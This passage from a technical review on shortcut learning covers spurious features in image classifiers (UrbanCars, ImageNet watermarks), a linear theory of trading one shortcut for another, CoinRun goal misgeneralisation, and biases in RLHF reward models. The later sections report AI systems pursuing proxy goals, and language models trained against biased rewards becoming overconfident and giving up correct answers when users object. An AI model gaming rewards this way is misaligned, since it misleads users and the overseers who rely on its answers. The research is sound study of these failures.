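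The researchers found a similar contrast in a small Transformer, but SGD's advantage disappeared when they added layer normalisation or the usual fully connected layers, or changed the loss function.

### Whether m belongs to the data, the network or the training

The data determine which features a network could use and strongly influence which one it prefers. With the network and optimiser fixed, enlarging a circle, brightening a pixel or adding training examples changed how strongly a network relied on a feature, and sometimes which feature dominated. But networks with different activation functions, or trained with different optimisers, also relied on the same features to different degrees. A value of m measured by randomisation therefore applies to a particular architecture, training method and amount of data, and would have to be measured again for a deeper network trained on ten times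 the data.

Earlier training also affects which feature a network prefers. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining supplies part of a complex feature's description in advance, so a network can adopt the feature after fewer examples of the new task. This would lower N_min if pretraining had taught the network about the core feature, and could also lower N_max if it had made complex spurious cues easier to recognise.

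None of these studies measures m when there are many spurious features. Hermann and colleagues and Dragutinović and colleagues each use data with one designated shortcut, and Marty and colleagues use images with two spurious features. Size, brightness and description length can help predict which of two known features will dominate, but they do not identify three shortcuts among 1,000 unlabelled candidates.

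Description length comes closest to predicting in general which feature a network will prefer, but estimating it for a spurious feature requires data in which no other feature predicts the label. An experimenter who can build such a dataset can usually also build an environment in which the spurious feature is uninformative, and this does not require predicting whether the network will use that feature.

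## Networks that use several shortcuts at once: UrbanCars and images with four spurious features

In Shah and colleagues' slab experiments, networks used the simplest feature and ignored hundreds of others. But researchers have found networks that use two, four or eight shortcuts at once when images contain several spurious features that are about equally easy to learn, each of which sometimes predicts the wrong label.

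### Cars, backgrounds and nearby objects

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious features. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The task is to label the car as urban (such as a sedan or hatchback) or country (such as a truck or van). The spurious features are the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and the object, such as a stop sign or a cow.

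The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images. The researchers chose the two independently, so both match in 90.25% of the images, only the background conflicts in 4.75%, only the object in another 4.75%, and both in 0.25%. All combinations are equally common in the test set.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way. Its test accuracy was 97.6% when they weighted each combination of car, background and object by its share of the training set. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background conflicted with the car, 11.2 points lower when only the object did, and 69.2 points lower when both did.

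So m was at least 2. When only one feature conflicted, the car and the matching feature together usually outweighed it. A network that used only the background would have got almost every image with a conflicting background wrong, and changing the object would have made no difference. The network still got 28.4% of the images right when both features conflicted, so it also used the car to some extent. Testing the two features separately would have made the problem look much smaller, because their individual gaps add up to only 26.5 points.

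The network learned the background shortcut faster than the object shortcut. On a balanced validation set, its predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time after one epoch. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%.

### Reducing one gap widens the other

Li and colleagues next tried methods designed to remove shortcuts. Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, and group subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size. Both need labels for the spurious features, which the researchers supplied for the background, the object or both. The percentages below are the average accuracies minus the reported gaps.

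| Method | Labels supplied | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO | background | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Group subsampling | background | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Group subsampling | object | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Group DRO | both | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
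| Group subsampling | both | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

Using labels for one feature reduced that feature's gap but widened the gap for the other. Two other methods had the same effect, though it was smallest for the last-layer retraining method of Kirichenko and colleagues. In every case, accuracy rose on images where both features conflict with the class, so the worst result improved even though one of the others got worse.

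Using labels for both features avoided the trade-off, but average accuracy fell to 71.1%, probably because subsampling left so few images. The training set has 8,000 images, according to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*, and the smallest of the eight groups has about ten. Subsampling by both labels cuts every group to that size, which leaves only about 80 images.

Some methods infer the groups instead of using group labels. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) divides the training data into environments using a briefly trained network. When that network was trained for one epoch, it relied mostly on the background, and EIIL reduced the background gap to 4.2 points but widened the object gap to 24.7. When it was trained for two epochs, EIIL reduced the object gap to 6.8 points but widened the background gap to 21.5. In each case, the inferred environments exposed mainly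 one shortcut.

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, alters the training images to break each shortcut and trains a separate last layer on each kind of alteration. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration a test image contains and weights the layers accordingly. The three gaps fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but the experimenter has to know the kinds of shortcut in advance.

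### Shortcuts in ordinary photographs

Li and colleagues put both shortcuts into UrbanCars, but they also found one in ImageNet that apparently nobody had noticed, a watermark in Chinese characters on many training photographs of cartons. When they put a similar watermark on all the validation images, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. All the models they tested lost some accuracy, including several trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images.

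ImageNet networks also lose accuracy when textures or backgrounds change. This suggests that m is at least 3, although changing an object's texture may also make it harder to recognise for other reasons. The evidence that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another is weaker for ImageNet than for UrbanCars. For instance, training on images with altered textures increased the accuracy gain on watermarked carton images from 30 points to 36, a difference of only three images because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class.

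Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, report a related result for Transformers. They trained networks on versions of ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet, with informative backgrounds, informative watermarks, both or neither, then tested them on images with random backgrounds and watermarks. Networks trained with only informative backgrounds did worst, and those trained with only informative watermarks did much better. Networks trained with both had an accuracy between the two.

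Adding a weak shortcut therefore made the networks less vulnerable to a strong one. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a shortcut without knowing how strong it is could make a network rely more on a stronger one. Their comparison supports this for watermarks and backgrounds, but they varied the training data and did not test a method for removing shortcuts.

### Why the other gap widens

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the pattern in UrbanCars with a linear model. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

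X = (a Z_c Y, b₁Z₁Y, …, b_kZ_kY).

The first coordinate is the core feature, and the other k are spurious. Each Z is +1 when its feature agrees with the label and −1 otherwise. The Zs are independent given the label. The constants a and b₁, …, b_k set the sizes of the features.

If a feature has predictivity u, its salience is

s = log(u/(1 − u)).

| Predictivity u | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
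|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience s | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 |

Training can neutralise a spurious feature by randomising it, for instance by placing every car on a randomly chosen background. Logistic regression with unlimited data then gives that feature a weight of zero. Every other feature gets a weight equal to its salience divided by its size, so it adds or subtracts exactly its salience in the network's output. This follows because independent pieces of evidence add up when one expresses them as log-odds. If the core feature is right, the decision is correct when

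s_c + (saliences of agreeing features) − (saliences of conflicting features) > 0,

where the two brackets include only spurious features that training has not randomised.

Suppose the core feature has predictivity 0.90 and two spurious features each have predictivity 0.95, as the background and object do in UrbanCars. Randomising the background then changes the left-hand side as follows.

| Features that conflict with the label | Before | After |
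|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Background | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Object | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Background and object | −3.7 | −0.7 |

When only the object conflicts, the model classifies the image correctly before the change and incorrectly afterwards. The weight on the object has not changed, but the matching background no longer compensates for the conflicting object. Randomising the object still changes the output by the same amount, so the model relies on the object as much as before. A wider accuracy gap therefore does not by itself show greater reliance on the object, although Li and colleagues describe it that way.

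The last two rows also become equal, because a randomised background no longer affects any decision. In UrbanCars, group subsampling with background labels gave nearly equal accuracies of 56.2% and 56.8%.

Alavi proves that in this model, randomising another spurious feature during training never lowers worst-group accuracy. In the worst group, every spurious feature that still has weight conflicts with the label, so neutralising one can only help. Accuracy may fall in groups where the neutralised feature agrees with the label.

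Alavi discloses that AI tools helped formulate the claims, draft the proofs and run the experiments. The proof for logistic regression is short enough to check by hand, and simulation results are consistent with it. With 100,000 training examples, the rule and the fitted model gave different results in only 0.39% of 7,680 comparisons, and each of those cases was close to a tie.

### How many features training must randomise

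The core feature determines the prediction in every case if its salience exceeds the total salience of the spurious features that training has not randomised. Randomising the most salient spurious features first meets this condition while randomising as few features as possible.

Suppose the core feature has predictivity 0.90, and so salience 2.20, and there are five spurious features with predictivities 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55. Their saliences sum to 5.34. Randomising the strongest leaves 2.40, still slightly above the core feature's 2.20. Randomising the two strongest leaves 1.01, so two are enough even though the model uses all five, and m overstates how many need to be randomised.

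Now suppose there are 100 spurious features, each with a predictivity of 0.55, which is not much better than guessing, and a salience of only 0.20. Their combined salience is 20, and the core feature can outweigh at most ten of them, so training must randomise the other 90. With 1,000 such features it would have to randomise 990, so the number again grows linearly with d_s. The argument that a few environments are enough can therefore fail when there are many weak features.

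This requirement is strict because it covers even a group in which all the remaining spurious features conflict with the label at once. If each of the 100 features instead agreed or conflicted with the label at random in a new environment, many of their contributions would cancel. The model would then be about 79% accurate without any randomisation in training, compared with 90% for the core feature alone. A single spurious feature with a salience of 20 would always outweigh the core feature and reduce accuracy to 50%. Weak features are harder to remove than one strong feature, but they reduce accuracy less if they fail independently.

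The example with 100 features also relies on Alavi's model giving some weight to every feature with a predictivity above 0.5, unless training randomises it. The slab experiments contradict this, since Shah and colleagues' networks gave almost no weight to the slabs. All of Alavi's features are linear, so none is simpler than another, and the calculation assumes unlimited data and complete training. The example shows how many features training would have to randomise if a network used all of them, but not whether a real network would use them all.

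The model also leaves out availability. A feature's size cancels out of its contribution, so making a circle larger or a pixel brighter would have no effect. In Alavi's version for noise-free data, however, training leads to the maximum-margin classifier, and a feature's salience is its squared size. The rule for adding saliences is the same.

### Four spurious features in a ResNet-18

To see how well the rule describes a deep network, Alavi trained ResNet-18s from random weights to distinguish cats from dogs, with 4,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. Alavi added four features to each image: a patch in one corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each feature agreed with the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained five networks for each of the 16 ways to choose which features to randomise. The test set covered all 16 combinations of agreeing and conflicting features.

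With ordinary training, the networks reached 99.2% accuracy on data like the training set and 0.0% on the worst group. Using one spurious feature gives 95%, while a majority vote among all four, with ties broken at random, would give 99.3%, so the networks could gain accuracy by combining them.

A network that uses only the animal is about 73% accurate, which corresponds to a salience of about 1.0. Each spurious feature has a salience of 2.94, so under the rule, training must randomise all four. Randomising all four raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. When training randomised the patch, border and grating but not the tint, worst-group accuracy was only 20.5% with regularisation and 27.4% without it. The linear rule predicts a sharper change, with the network getting the whole worst group wrong until training randomises the last feature, but in real photographs some animals are much easier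 to recognise than others.

Alavi also checked how each group's accuracy changed when training randomised one more feature. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of the 512 comparisons, and 97.6% of those significant changes were in the predicted direction. Where the newly randomised feature had agreed with the label and another feature still conflicted with it, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average, the same kind of loss as in UrbanCars.

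Randomising another feature lowered a group's accuracy by 8.5 points, even though training had already randomised all the features that conflict with the label in that group. This contradicts one prediction, that the extra randomisation would not affect the group. Alavi attributes the drop to photographs in which the network misjudges the animal and the features that agree with the label had been correcting the mistake.

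The effects of the four spurious features were close to additive. For each image, Alavi measured how much the output changed when one feature changed, then added up these changes to predict accuracy when several features conflicted. The predictions explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy. Each network's decisions therefore depended on several shortcuts, not just the strongest one.

These shortcuts apparently also prevented the networks from learning much about cats and dogs. Retraining only the last layer on images with randomised features brought worst-group accuracy to 19.0%. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, a few examples that contradicted a single shortcut were enough for a network to learn the core feature. With four independent shortcuts, each wrong 5% of the time, more than two are wrong in only about four of the 8,000 training images. A network that combines all four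 therefore rarely makes an error that would force it to learn the animal's features.

With eight spurious features, randomising one rarely changed the predicted label, because the other seven outweighed it. A standard test that counted changed labels therefore found no shortcut in three of five networks, while a test that measured changes in the output found all eight. Randomising one feature at a time can thus undercount shortcuts in a trained network, as well as in a hypothetical majority vote.

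Alavi found the same trade-off in more realistic images by adding a copyright watermark to Waterbirds. The background agreed with the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet used both features.

| Randomised in training | Only background conflicts | Only watermark conflicts | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | not given | 93.5 | 93.4 |
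| Watermark | 86.2 | not given | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.2 |

The losses were much smaller than in UrbanCars, at 3.8 and 5.7 points, probably because the pretrained network already recognised birds well.

Imperfect shortcuts alone do not explain why these networks used several features. Shah and colleagues' noisy linear feature also allowed only 95% accuracy, yet their networks ignored slabs that would have corrected its errors. The slabs were much more complex than the linear feature, whereas a tint, a patch and a border are all easy to learn. Simplicity bias may still keep a network from using complex features, but it does not reduce m much when the data contain many simple spurious ones.

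### Penalties that change how many features a model uses

Regularisation can change m even when the data stay the same. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) compare penalties on the weights of a linear model whose inputs include causal features and shortcuts. An L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, tends to set many weights to zero, while an L2 penalty, the sum of their squares, tends to spread weight over related features.

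Suppose the target is Y = U, where U is a causal feature, and a shortcut S always equals U in the training data. Any weights on U and S that add up to one fit the data perfectly.

| Weight on U | Weight on S | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the causal feature U and the shortcut S are the same size, the L1 penalty favors neither, so training may put all the weight on S. If S were twice as large as U, it would need only half the weight, and the L1 penalty would always select it. The L2 penalty splits the weight evenly between features of the same size, which limits the damage if S becomes unreliable but also halves the weight on U.

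An L2 penalty can increase the weight on a shortcut, although Hong and colleagues claim that it never does. Suppose Y = U again, but S has a correlation of only 0.5 with U, and both have variance 1. Without a penalty, regression on unlimited data gives S no weight. An L2 penalty of strength 1 gives U a weight of 0.47 and S a weight of 0.13. Their proof shows that the penalty shrinks weights along certain directions that combine features, but this can still increase an individual weight.

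A lower m is therefore not always better. The L1 penalty can reduce the number of features a model uses by discarding the causal one, while the L2 penalty can increase m but make the model rely less on each shortcut.

### Why using more spurious features can help

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model may do better when its environment changes if it uses a more diverse set of spurious features. Lin and colleagues studied WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a pretrained network and a fine-tuned version of it. They found that the averaged network often gave the right answer when both original networks were wrong, and that these cases contributed significantly to the method's success on unfamiliar data.

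Averaging two models can give the right answer even when both are wrong. For example, two models might classify a picture of a dog by choosing the class with the highest score. Both use the same core feature, but each also uses a different spurious feature, and in this picture the two spurious features favour different wrong classes.

| | Dog | Cat | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
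| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both models misclassify the image, but their average classifies it correctly. Averaging preserves the evidence from the core feature because it is the same in both models, while the spurious evidence is split between two classes.

Suppose there are ten classes and, in a new environment, each spurious feature favours a class at random. Each model is right only 10% of the time. Their average is wrong only if both features favour the same wrong class, so it is right 91% of the time. With two classes, accuracy rises less, from 50% to 75%.

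The improvement shrinks if one model is much more confident than the other. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks are often overconfident, which increases the influence of their mistakes on the average. They propose correcting for this before averaging. A later paper, *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (2026), likewise treats the diversity of learned features as a main reason some methods work better in new environments than ordinary training does.

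Diversification does not help if all the spurious features favour the same wrong class. In the ten-class example, the averaged model is then as wrong as the two original models. In UrbanCars, when only the background or only the object conflicted, the other shortcut helped the ordinarily trained network stay above 80% accuracy, but when both conflicted, accuracy fell to 28.4%. Removing one shortcut took away that help but improved the worst case. Whether a larger m is harmful therefore depends on whether the spurious features are likely to fail together.

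## Simple proxies in learned goals: CoinRun and reward models

The networks discussed so far learned to label inputs, but networks can also learn to pursue a goal or to score how good something is. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives rewards, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If two goals earn the same reward in every training level, the rewards don't show which one the designer intended. A proxy is a goal based on a spurious feature, and pursuing it earns reward in training but may not elsewhere.

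### A coin at the end of every level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

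When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Low reward alone doesn't establish this, because an agent that had lost its skills would also get low reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scored its agents on the proxy goal, and found that agents with low reward could still pursue it.

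The agent trained by Langosco and colleagues missed the coin less often than an agent would if it could not see the coin and only ran into it by accident. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found an advantage of 3.63% and suggested that it might come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, retraining the last layer could not make the agent pursue it.

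The agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. They shared a convolutional network but learned different proxies from the one spurious feature Langosco and colleagues had planted, the coin's position. The critic learned "be at the wall" and gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The actor learned "move right", and when the researchers made the wall permeable, it ran through in all 114 cases in which it got that far.

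### Breaking the proxy with a few random coins

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising its position in only 2% of levels, about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. They used ordinary training on the pooled levels, without an invariance-based method.

An agent that always ran to the end would still succeed in the other 98% of levels, so learning to pursue the coin could raise its success rate by at most two percentage points. Shah and colleagues' networks had a larger incentive to learn the 7-slab, since they gave up about five points of accuracy by using only the noisy linear feature. The coin is presumably much easier to learn than a 7-slab, which would explain why a weaker incentive was enough.

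A maze experiment shows that varying the goal's location does not always work so quickly. An agent trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. One possible reason is that when the region is small, going to the corner first still brings the agent close to the cheese. In a CoinRun level with a randomly placed coin, by contrast, running to the end usually earns nothing. The effect of variation may therefore depend on how much reward the agent loses when the proxy fails, as well as how often it fails.

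### Colour against shape

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on location. At test time it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way.

This doesn't necessarily show a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) redesigned the objects to remove other differences, any of which could have made one object more available to the network than the other. It also points out that the goal is ambiguous, since going to the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted a line.

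A forced choice also cannot show how many cues an agent uses. An agent that weighted colour 60% and shape 40% would choose the gem every time, as would one that used colour alone.

### What experiments with one or two proxies can show about m

The CoinRun experiment cannot show that m, the number of spurious features a trained network uses, is generally small. It still seems to be the strongest example for the argument about environments, because the agent appears to rely on one simple feature and a small amount of variation breaks that reliance.

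The designers had already removed most of the candidate spurious features. In the maze with the yellow line, for example, the generator randomised the layout, maze size, goal position and background textures, so none of these could reliably lead to the reward. When the data are built to contain only one or two spurious features, m cannot be much larger. Placing the coin at random also breaks every position-based proxy at once, including "move right" and "be at the wall", so its success does not show how many such proxies the agent had.

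Langosco and colleagues suggest that proxies tend to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they use simpler features or give more frequent feedback. They did not measure how simple either goal was in CoinRun, and say only that moving right appears easier for the agent to learn.

Another of their experiments fits the second explanation better. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. The researchers suggest that it learned to collect keys partly because this goal was less sparse than opening chests.

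### Reward models as classifiers of pairs

Designers of CoinRun can write down the reward, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. Developers of language models therefore often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to give the chosen response a higher score, and a language model is then trained to produce responses with high scores. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two responses, the usual model of the probability that people prefer the first is

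P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Fitting this model means minimising the logistic loss with the score difference as the margin. A reward model therefore classifies pairs of responses, and any feature that tends to differ between chosen and rejected responses can become a shortcut.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models for reliance on length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite responses, strengthening one feature and changing the rest as little as possible. They then compared how often the reward models and a majority of three human judges preferred the version with more of that feature.

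On average, the reward models gave the longer version a higher score 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the models penalised jargon only slightly, and much less than people did. The models favoured lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and favoured agreement with the user slightly less often than people did.

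These features were weak predictors in the training data. When only one response in a pair was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the biases to such imbalances and do not mention simplicity bias.

The weakness of each predictor may also explain why learning one shortcut does not prevent a reward model from learning others. If list formatting were the only feature in use, its weight would stop growing at a margin of log(0.655/0.345) ≈ 0.64. The gradient on examples that agree with it would still be 0.345, down from 0.5 at the start of training, which leaves plenty for learning other features. In the gradient starvation experiments, by contrast, a nearly perfect shortcut removed most of the gradient. This explanation extends the classifier results to reward models, and Bharadwaj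 and colleagues' experiments do not test it.

### Several biases in the same model

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five biases in each of five reward models, including the leader of a standard leaderboard at the time. Accuracy here means how often a model scores the correct answer above an incorrect one.

| Feature | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Expand a correct solution from about 171 words to 477 | Accuracy rises in the oldest model and falls in several newer ones |
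| Hedging | Begin the correct answer with an expression of doubt | Accuracy falls by an average of 22.6% |
| Position | Move the correct answer within a list of options | Differences of 2% to 28% between positions |
| Agreement | Have the user suggest a wrong answer | Models agree in 24% to 63% of cases, on questions they otherwise get right |
| Writing style | Compare scores with how typical a text is of particular language models | Average correlations of 0.08 to 0.12, and 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models |

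All five models had statistically significant biases of every kind. The result for style is only a correlation, but the researchers changed the other four features directly, so m is at least four for each model. The direction of a bias can vary. The developers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can create a bias against long answers.

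Four is only a lower bound. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes another group's automated audit of one of these models. The model rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a strong language model judge counted against a response. One was putting three spaces between words, which few people would have thought to check. The judge may have its own biases, so 10 is not an exact count of shortcuts.

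Agreement with the user is only partly a spurious feature, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the responses people prefer are only somewhat more validating on average. The difference varies between datasets and is often largest where agreement is appropriate. In principle, an invariance-based method could use this variation by treating each preference dataset as a different environment. But agreement is useful when the user is right, so a method that discarded it altogether would lose information.

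### Correcting one bias

In UrbanCars, reducing one accuracy gap widened another. Lamparth and colleagues looked for a similar effect in language models. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a fixed reward model and subtracted λ/100 from a response's reward for each token (a word or part of a word) it contained. The figures are averages over four training runs.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
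|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the strongest penalty, the model was significantly more confident and less often right, though confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen. How often it gave in to the user did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training pressure moved from length to confidence. The experiment shows that the penalty caused both the rise in confidence and the fall in accuracy, but not that greater confidence caused the errors.

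The reward model itself did not start to rely more on confidence, because the researchers never retrained it. Their theory shows how the language model's behaviour can change anyway. Suppose the reward is φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃, where φ₁ is length, φ₂ is confidence and φ₃ is true quality. Before training, the three follow a Gaussian distribution with means of zero, variances of one and covariances Σᵢⱼ. Training maximises the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model moves from its starting point. The average confidence after training is then

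(Σ₁₂ + 1 + Σ₂₃)/β with the full reward,
(1 + Σ₂₃)/β once φ₁ has been removed.

If longer responses tend to be less confident (Σ₁₂ = −0.5), confidence and quality are uncorrelated (Σ₂₃ = 0), and β = 1, removing length from the reward raises average confidence from 0.5 to 1. The weight on confidence hasn't changed, but rewarding length had lowered confidence. Similarly, if longer responses tend to be better (Σ₁₃ = 0.5), removing length lowers average quality from 1.5 to 1. These effects come from correlations between features and do not require simplicity bias.

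Retraining can reduce several biases in a reward model at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on examples in which the rejected response had too much of a feature such as length. Correcting length alone lowered the preference for longer responses by 15.2 percentage points. Correcting length, jargon and vagueness together lowered it by 14.9 points and lowered the preferences for jargon and vagueness by more than 20 points each. Scores on a general benchmark dropped by about 0.9%. However, these tests used fixed pairs of responses and did not involve training a language model against the corrected reward.

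Lamparth and colleagues argue that this omission matters. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift.

Most corrections also require someone to identify the bias first. *BiasReducer* (2026) makes this criticism of existing methods that edit a trained reward model. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), which targets several shortcuts at once, lists its use of prior knowledge about those shortcuts as a limitation.

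### Whether these biases are simple

The link between reward-model biases and simplicity bias is mostly an interpretation. Lamparth and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues as a precedent for one cue replacing another, but explain their own result by correlations between features. Fein and colleagues call some biases "low-complexity", meaning that subtracting one direction from the model's internal activations largely removes them. The term refers to how easy a bias is to correct after training rather than how easily a network learns it.

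Some of these features are simple in an everyday sense. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters and paragraphing by counting breaks. Agreement with the user is less simple, because recognising it requires comparing the response with what the user said. Fein and colleagues could not remove it with a single direction without also losing useful agreement or introducing other drawbacks. Yet all five of their models relied on both agreement and length. In this respect, the reward models are more like the image networks that combined four planted shortcuts than the slab networks that used only the simplest feature.

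## Whether fewer used features means fewer environments: removing shortcuts one after another

The last step of the argument from simplicity bias assumes that if a network uses only m of the d_s spurious features in its data, the training environments need to vary only those m. This holds if the network relies on the core feature once its shortcuts stop working, but not if it switches to other spurious features. Two results cast doubt on the assumption. Penalising length made a language model more confident, and correcting for the background in UrbanCars widened the accuracy gap for the object beside the car.

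### How a mixture of spurious features can look invariant

The theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires more than d_s environments because spurious features that vary separately can have a mixture that appears stable. In their Gaussian model, the spurious features z in environment e have mean yμ_e and variance σ_e² in every coordinate. If a single feature has mean ya and variance v, the best weight for it in a linear classifier is 2a/v. A mixture p · z, where p has length 1, has mean y(p · μ_e) and variance σ_e². Its best weight is therefore the same in every environment if some number c satisfies

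p · μ_e = cσ_e² for every training environment e.

Here is an example with two spurious features and the mixture 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂. The means are those for positive examples.

| Environment | Mean of (z₁, z₂) | Variance | Mean of the mixture | Best weight on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 2.5) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Neither feature alone satisfies the invariance constraint in the first two environments. The best weight on z₁ is 2 in one and 0 in the other, and the best weight on z₂ is 1 and 2.5, respectively. But the best weight on the mixture is 2 in both, so a predictor that uses the core features and this mixture satisfies the constraint. It also has a lower loss than one that uses only the core features, because the mixture adds information about the label. The third environment rules out this mixture, and no other mixture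 satisfies all three equations.

Dividing the condition by c turns it into one linear equation per environment, with d_s unknowns. A system of d_s or fewer equations has a solution if the means are linearly independent, but a system of d_s + 1 equations generally has none. With 1,000 spurious features and four environments, the solutions form a 996-dimensional family.

In the example, a classifier that used only the mixture would be right 84% of the time in the first environment and 92% in the second. If the core features allowed only 69% accuracy, this purely spurious classifier would do better in training, but its accuracy would fall to 16% and 8% if the spurious means were reversed. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such classifiers exist under similar conditions. In their simulations with variance 1, a purely spurious classifier typically outperformed one that used the core features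 until the number of environments was close to the number of spurious dimensions minus the number of core dimensions.

### What training finds

The theorem describes the best solution to the objective, which training might not reach. Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained predictors with invariant risk minimisation on data with three core and six spurious dimensions. When the spurious means were reversed, predictors trained on up to six environments generally did about as badly as ordinarily trained ones, but those trained on seven did much better.

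Training occasionally found the invariant predictor with only six environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that this is because, with six environments and six spurious dimensions, the better-scoring spurious solution is a single point, which an optimiser can easily miss. This reduced the number of environments needed by at most one. But training also often collapsed to the ordinary solution unless the researchers tuned the penalty and learning rate carefully.

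The model also leaves out the differences in complexity that simplicity bias depends on. All its spurious features are linear, and a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way would generally put some weight on each, so m would equal d_s. For m to be smaller, most of the spurious features would have to be harder to learn, as the slabs were.

Suppose a network uses three of 1,000 spurious features. If the data did not contain the other 997, the theorem would apply to the remaining three, and four environments would be enough. To connect the theorem to simplicity bias, someone would have to prove that training under the invariance constraint proceeds as if those 997 features were absent. Showing that ordinary training ignores them is not enough, because ordinary training lets the network keep using its three shortcuts.

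In gradient starvation, a strong shortcut's large margins shrink the gradient for other features. If the constraint makes the shortcut unusable, those margins disappear and the gradient for other features grows again. Shah and colleagues' networks learned the slabs when the linear feature was absent, but not when it was only noisy. Whether a network replaces a shortcut with another feature may therefore depend on whether training removes the shortcut completely or only makes it less reliable.

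### Training a second model on what the first ignored

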